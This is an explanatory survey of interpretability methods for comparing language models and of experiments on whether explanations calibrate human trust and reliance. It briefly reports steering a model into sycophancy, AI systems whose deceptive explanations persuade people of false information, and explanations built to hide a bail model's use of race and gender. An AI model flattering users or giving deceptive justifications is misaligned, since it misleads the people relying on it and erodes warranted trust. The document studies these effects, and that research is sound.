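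Researchers comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found features exclusive to each model, including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening either feature shifted its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model. The researchers also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they hadn't known about.

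These were selected examples. Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates for further testing. Across five runs with different seeds or amounts of reserved space, the party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and several narrower features in only two or three. Calling the party feature "exclusive" means that Qwen's direction for it has no linear counterpart in Llama, which may still have a concept of party alignment.

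### Concepts defined by people

Another way to compare models is to choose a concept first and then look for it in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that tested for predefined concepts in a network's neurons or layers. The bank could collect letters about late payments and letters about other subjects, then look in each model for a direction that separates the two groups. It could also strengthen that direction and see whether the credit score changes. The models don't need to have any neurons in common, because the letters define the concept.

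This only finds concepts that someone thought to look for. If the letters about late payments are also longer, the direction may represent length instead. A model may also represent a concept without using it for the decision, so the bank should also test the effect on the score.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder's shared features to transfer a predefined concept from Llama to Qwen. They took a direction in Llama for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They then found the shared features closest to it and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to closer ones. Adding this average to Qwen's activity made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The original direction didn't come from the crosscoder and wasn't very close to any one of its features, so this is good evidence that the shared features correspond across the two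 models, at least for this trait.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

A common feature space would be easier to build if networks learned similar representations on their own. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) states that networks trained on different data and tasks converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

Much of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they used a vision model to find the 10 most similar images and a language model to find the 10 captions most similar to its caption, then counted the image-caption pairs that appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

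Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the trend comes from the size of the networks. They examined several measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Deeper ones have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs of inputs many times, find the threshold $\tau$ that chance scores rarely exceed, and rescale the observed score $s$:

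$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large networks scores 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. Both pairs get a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent increase disappears. In the real data, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbor overlap and language performance stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs.

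Vision and language models may agree only coarsely on which items are similar. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for nearest neighbors among 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024, the overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may pick any other car as the nearest neighbor of a car, but in a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between two models that process the same kind of data remained stable, which is more encouraging for comparing one language model with another.

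Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that these studies disagree partly because they test different things. An item's 10 nearest neighbors among millions are much closer to it than its 10 nearest among a thousand, so a larger collection makes the test stricter. If the number of neighbors grows with the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable. They also show that calibrating the best of many layer matches can itself remove a trend, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

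Some of the similarity may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A high score between two trained models may therefore partly reflect their shared architecture. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Mamba models spread their activity over more dimensions than comparable transformers, so the overall geometry can differ across architectures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence wouldn't establish that models are recovering the structure of reality.

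### What would convergence change?

If the distances between inputs were all the same in two networks, a rotation could map one network's activity onto the other's. Every direction along which the inputs vary in one network would then have a counterpart in the other, and a single dictionary of features could describe both. Matching nearest neighbors alone doesn't guarantee this.

Even if the two models converged on the same features, separately trained dictionaries would still differ, since even two dictionaries for one model overlap only partly. The bank would still have to use the same dictionary for both models.

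Models that converge on the same representations could still use them differently. Suppose both of the bank's models represent late payments and low savings with identical activity, but one gives them weights of 3 and 1 and the other weights of 1 and 3, like the retrained models in the earlier example. Any measure of similarity at that layer would give a perfect score, although late payments count three times as much in the first model as in the second. To discover this, the bank would have to change the representation of late payments in both models and compare the effects on the predicted risk.

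## How can one tell whether an explanation supports a user's trust?

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person reading it. A loan officer who sees a model's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it, and only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation improves that decision.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behavior, such as following a recommendation. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust relative to a "contract", which is something specific that a model should do, such as predict defaults accurately or treat men and women alike. People trust a model to fulfill a contract if they believe it can and they accept the risk that it won't. If nothing is at stake, there is no trust to measure. Trust usually increases reliance, but either can occur without the other.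 Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone who doesn't trust a bank advisor may still decide that following the advice is the best option.

A model is trustworthy if it can fulfill the contract, and trust is warranted if it results from this ability. Suppose the officers trust the new credit model because its screen looks professional. If the bank put a worse model behind the same screen, they would trust it just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the current model is good. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

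An explanation should therefore raise trust only in a model that can fulfill its contract, and lower trust in one that can't. An explanation may even make a weak model useful. Jacovi and colleagues consider a model that does no better than guessing overall but is more likely to be right about some groups than others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, people can tell when to follow the model, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

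### Acceptance, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Suppose the officers decide 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of a model that is right in 80 of them. One group sees explanation A with each recommendation, and another sees explanation B:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 6 |
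| Acceptance | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 82% | 88% |

Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no recommendation gives the right answer, so the officers' accuracy is 76 + 6 = 82% with A and 74 + 14 = 88% with B. A researcher who measured only acceptance would prefer A, although it leads to six more mistakes. An acceptance rate equal to the model's accuracy, as with B, does not by itself show that officers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Officers who accepted 80% of the recommendations at random would accept 64 right ones and reject 4 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 68%.

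Neither column shows whether the explanation helped. Finding out requires a third group who see the recommendations without any explanation. If this group also reaches 88%, B adds nothing.

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues ask people for an answer before they see the recommendation, because otherwise someone who would have given the same answer anyway seems to be relying on the model. They count only cases where the person and the model disagree at first, and calculate two ratios:

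$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the officers' first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases where the model is right and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong, and they never change an answer that the model agrees with. The model can then correct them in 20 cases and mislead them in 16. With A, it corrects them in 16 of the 20 cases (80%) and misleads them in 10 of the 16, so they keep their right answer in the other 6 (37.5%). With B, it corrects them in 14 of the 20 (70%) and misleads them in 2 of the 16, so they keep their right answer in the other 14 (87.5%).

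Schemmer and colleagues also give an overall standard: the final decisions must be more accurate than both the people alone (76% here) and the model alone (80%). Both groups meet this standard, so the two ratios are more informative.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each answer turned out right. If a model is right in 90% of cases of a certain kind, following it is sensible even in the other 10%. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's first answer and the model's. Let $R$ be the ideal decision-maker's accuracy, $P$ the people's actual accuracy, and $R_m$ the best accuracy possible for someone who follows the model in the same share of disagreements as they do. With $\Delta$ as the gap between $R$ and the better of the person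 and the model alone,

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - P}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. If the information in each case always reveals who is right, the ideal decision-maker follows the model in 20 of the 36 disagreements and gets 96 cases right, so $\Delta$ is 16 points:

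| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which officers follow the model (ideal: 56%) | 72% | 44% |
| Best accuracy at that rate | 90% | 92% |
| Reliance loss | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With A, the officers lose some correct decisions by following the model too often, and more by following it in the wrong cases. The figure of 96 is a best case. If nothing in the cases shows whether the model or the officer is right, the ideal decision-maker can only follow the model every time and get 80 right. The true limit lies between 80 and 96, and Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it from the data.

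### Asking people

Questionnaires are a much easier way to measure trust. The systematic review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found that some studies use a single question. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends using a longer list of statements and repeating the questionnaire during an experiment, because trust can fall sharply after one strange error.

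*Features of Explainability* (2022) reproduces a trust scale with eight statements. One of them ends, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Agreeing with this statement raises the score, even though nobody should agree with it about a model that is right in 80% of cases. Agreement lowers the score only for the statement about being "wary" of the system. The scale therefore measures how much people trust a system, but not whether their trust is justified.

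Hoffman and colleagues also developed a satisfaction scale, which measures how far people feel they understand a system rather than whether they actually do. Eight volunteers gave an average of 42.75 points to good explanations of things like cruise control and 30.00 to deliberately bad ones, a difference that was only marginally significant.

Questionnaire scores predict behavior to some extent. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that people with more trust used the AI's explanations slightly more often and the underlying evidence slightly less often. Low trust led one participant to check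 the AI's claims, as one would want: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

The *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) had people decide 15 loan applications with each of two AI systems. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts' trust was better matched to each system. Using two systems comes close to the test of Jacovi and colleagues, and the results suggest that some of the novices' extra trust was unwarranted.

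### Choosing the better of two models

The most relevant experiment for a bank with two candidate models comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. The first relied on words such as "Posting", and they trained the second after removing many such words. The first was more accurate on test posts from the same source, at 94.0% against 88.6%, but much less accurate on a new collection of websites about the two subjects, at 57.3% against 69.0%.

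People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for a few posts, with at most six words highlighted in each. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. In each version of the experiment, most of the 100 participants chose correctly, even though the better classifier had the lower test accuracy. Participants did better when a program selected posts that covered many different important words than when the posts were random.

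This is good evidence that explanations can help people choose between models. The conditions were favorable, because one classifier relied on words that were obviously irrelevant to religion. It would be harder to choose between two credit models that both use income and debt but weigh them differently. Participants also did well with a simpler explainer, which deletes words until the prediction changes, although LIME did better.

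A second experiment used a deliberately bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have grown suspicious simply because the researchers asked them the same questions twice. It also tested only a bad model, so it can't show whether the explanations would have preserved trust in a good one.

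### Predicting what a model will do

In another common test, people predict a model's output from its explanation. People who can do this understand something about the model, but that may not help them make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared prediction with decision-making in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

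In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct) but trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar meals. In the second, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals:

| | Accuracy | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46% | — |
| Recommendations only | 68% | 3.17 |
| Recommendations with explanations | 74% | 3.56 |

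This time, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68) than when it showed similar meals (3.44). But when the AI was wrong, they were right only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. A researcher would therefore have been misled by using the prediction task to judge which explanation people trust more when making decisions, or by using their trust to judge which one better helps them catch errors.

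Buçinca and colleagues think people have to study the explanations in the prediction task but can skip them when making decisions. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, most preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, but only 19 people were in the group without them. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%.

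In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of a model's presentation from that of its predictions. Across their experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights and prediction or only the prediction. The researchers chose the apartments so that every group saw the same predictions, with one exception near the end.

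People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output and, in the first experiment, reported slightly more confidence in the model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following the model would usually have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, even though the weights showed its cause. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. Understanding how a model calculates its output therefore doesn't guarantee that people notice when the output is wrong.

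### Do people make better decisions?

Final decisions matter most to the bank. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions when people already see how confident the model is. This is a demanding comparison, since a confidence score is easy to show and often indicates when a model is likely to be wrong. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. Each group had about 100 participants, and the researchers made sure that the model was about as accurate as people working alone.

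For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that supported the recommendation. Given the group sizes and the spread of the results, the margin of error for this difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so a substantial benefit from the highlighting is unlikely. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, including the admission test, where a human had written them.

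The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining only the recommended answer tended to improve decisions when the model was right and worsen them when it was wrong. The researchers therefore also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

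Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the results for the admission test. People followed the model somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the drop came from following it on the wrong questions, so warning them to be more skeptical in general would not have helped much.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. About half saw the model's recommendations alone, and the rest also saw LIME's highlighted words:

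| | Recommendation only | With LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before the recommendation | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the recommendation | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People corrected more of their own mistakes when they saw explanations, though the difference was just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their ability to resist wrong advice hardly changed. A trust questionnaire would not have detected this effect. The model's usual accuracy was 86%, but the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was right only half the time, so the final accuracies are weak evidence of how the system would perform in practice. Neither group did significantly better with the model than without it.

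Results elsewhere are mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of explanations that scored individual features. The explanations improved appropriate reliance in two studies, reduced it in two and had no effect in one. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions whether or not AI advice came with an explanation. An average effect close to zero can mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. The experiments with separate results for right and wrong advice suggest that this mix of help and harm is at least part of the reason.

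### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also win trust by leaving something out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates. They had first surveyed 47 law students, who considered race and gender the least acceptable features and the other two the most relevant. Then 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three sets of rules that imitated it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

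| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and court dates only | 88% |

All three sets of rules gave the same output as the model in 97% to 99% of test cases. This is possible because other features, such as a person's zip code, can carry much of the same information as race. So a close match with a model's outputs doesn't show that an explanation names the features the model uses. The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. When six other students could explore different explanations of the model interactively, only one trusted the model.

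Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), people judged news headlines and trivia after an AI labeled them true or false, with or without giving a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen people's belief in false information.

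The reasons don't have to be deceptive to have this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people did not overrule wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7% of cases) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, following it more often is enough to raise appropriate reliance. In the example with 100 cases, accepting another 5% of both the right and the wrong recommendations would add 4 correct decisions and 1 mistake.

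Written explanations also complicate the measurement because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes, advice and explanation can each be right or wrong independently. If an officer rejects a correct recommendation because the stated reason is false, a measure based on final decisions counts this as a mistake, even though the officer noticed a real problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, so they may also overlook false reasons.

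### Separating appearance from content

Most of these experiments used one model, or several presentations of the same predictions. If people follow a model's recommendations more often when words are highlighted, they may have learned something about the model from those words, or the highlighting may just have made the recommendations look well-founded. Comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate these effects.

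Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, included the right control. Their participants also judged hotel reviews, and some saw the model's recommendation with randomly highlighted words, as many as in the real explanation. Even random highlights significantly increased acceptance of the recommendation. Guo and colleagues report that both accuracy and acceptance were lowest with the recommendation alone, higher with random highlights, and highest with real ones. The increase from random highlights reflects the appearance of an explanation, and the further increase from real highlights reflects its content.

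Participants probably made better decisions with meaningless highlights because the model was consistently better than they were, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. With a weaker model, the same highlights could make decisions worse. Participants did best when they saw no explanation but learned how accurate the model was.

*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) varied the quality of both the AI and its LIME explanations. People made the best decisions with a good AI and good explanations. But how far they moved toward the AI's answer depended first on the quality of its predictions, then on whether it came with an explanation, and not necessarily on how good the explanation was. Users of the poor AI were more sensitive to the quality of the explanations.

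The bank could also use the old model's explanations as a control for the new model's. All officers would see the new model's recommendations. One group would also see the new model's explanations, a second would see the old model's explanations for the same applicants in the same format, and a third would see no explanation. This would work only for applicants on whom the models agree, since the old model's explanation would otherwise support the opposite decision. If both kinds of explanation helped officers equally, the benefit would come from something not specific to the new model, such as general information about the applicant or the mere look of an explanation. The experiment would also show whether differences between the two models' attributions matter to the people who use them.

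### When do explanations help?

Explanations seem most useful when they reveal a mistake that the reader can recognize, such as using snow to identify wolves. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, non-experts marked words that the worse religion classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, each taking less than four minutes per person, the classifier was much more accurate on the new websites. The participants didn't need to know anything about machine learning, because they knew which words had to do with religion.

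*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites research suggesting that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people check the model's answer. A loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay, but if an explanation gives low income as the main reason for a rejection, the officer can look at the payslips and may find that someone entered the income incorrectly.

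Explanations can also help when people follow a good model too rarely. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, and explanations led them to accept more of it. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because they could cause someone who already trusts the model to rely on it too much.

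The way people work with the model matters too. In the third apartment experiment of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants first estimated every price without the model. Those who then saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than people who saw the weights in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the strange apartments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment's combination of features was unusual. The researchers think the weights had given people too much to look at, so they missed the three bathrooms.
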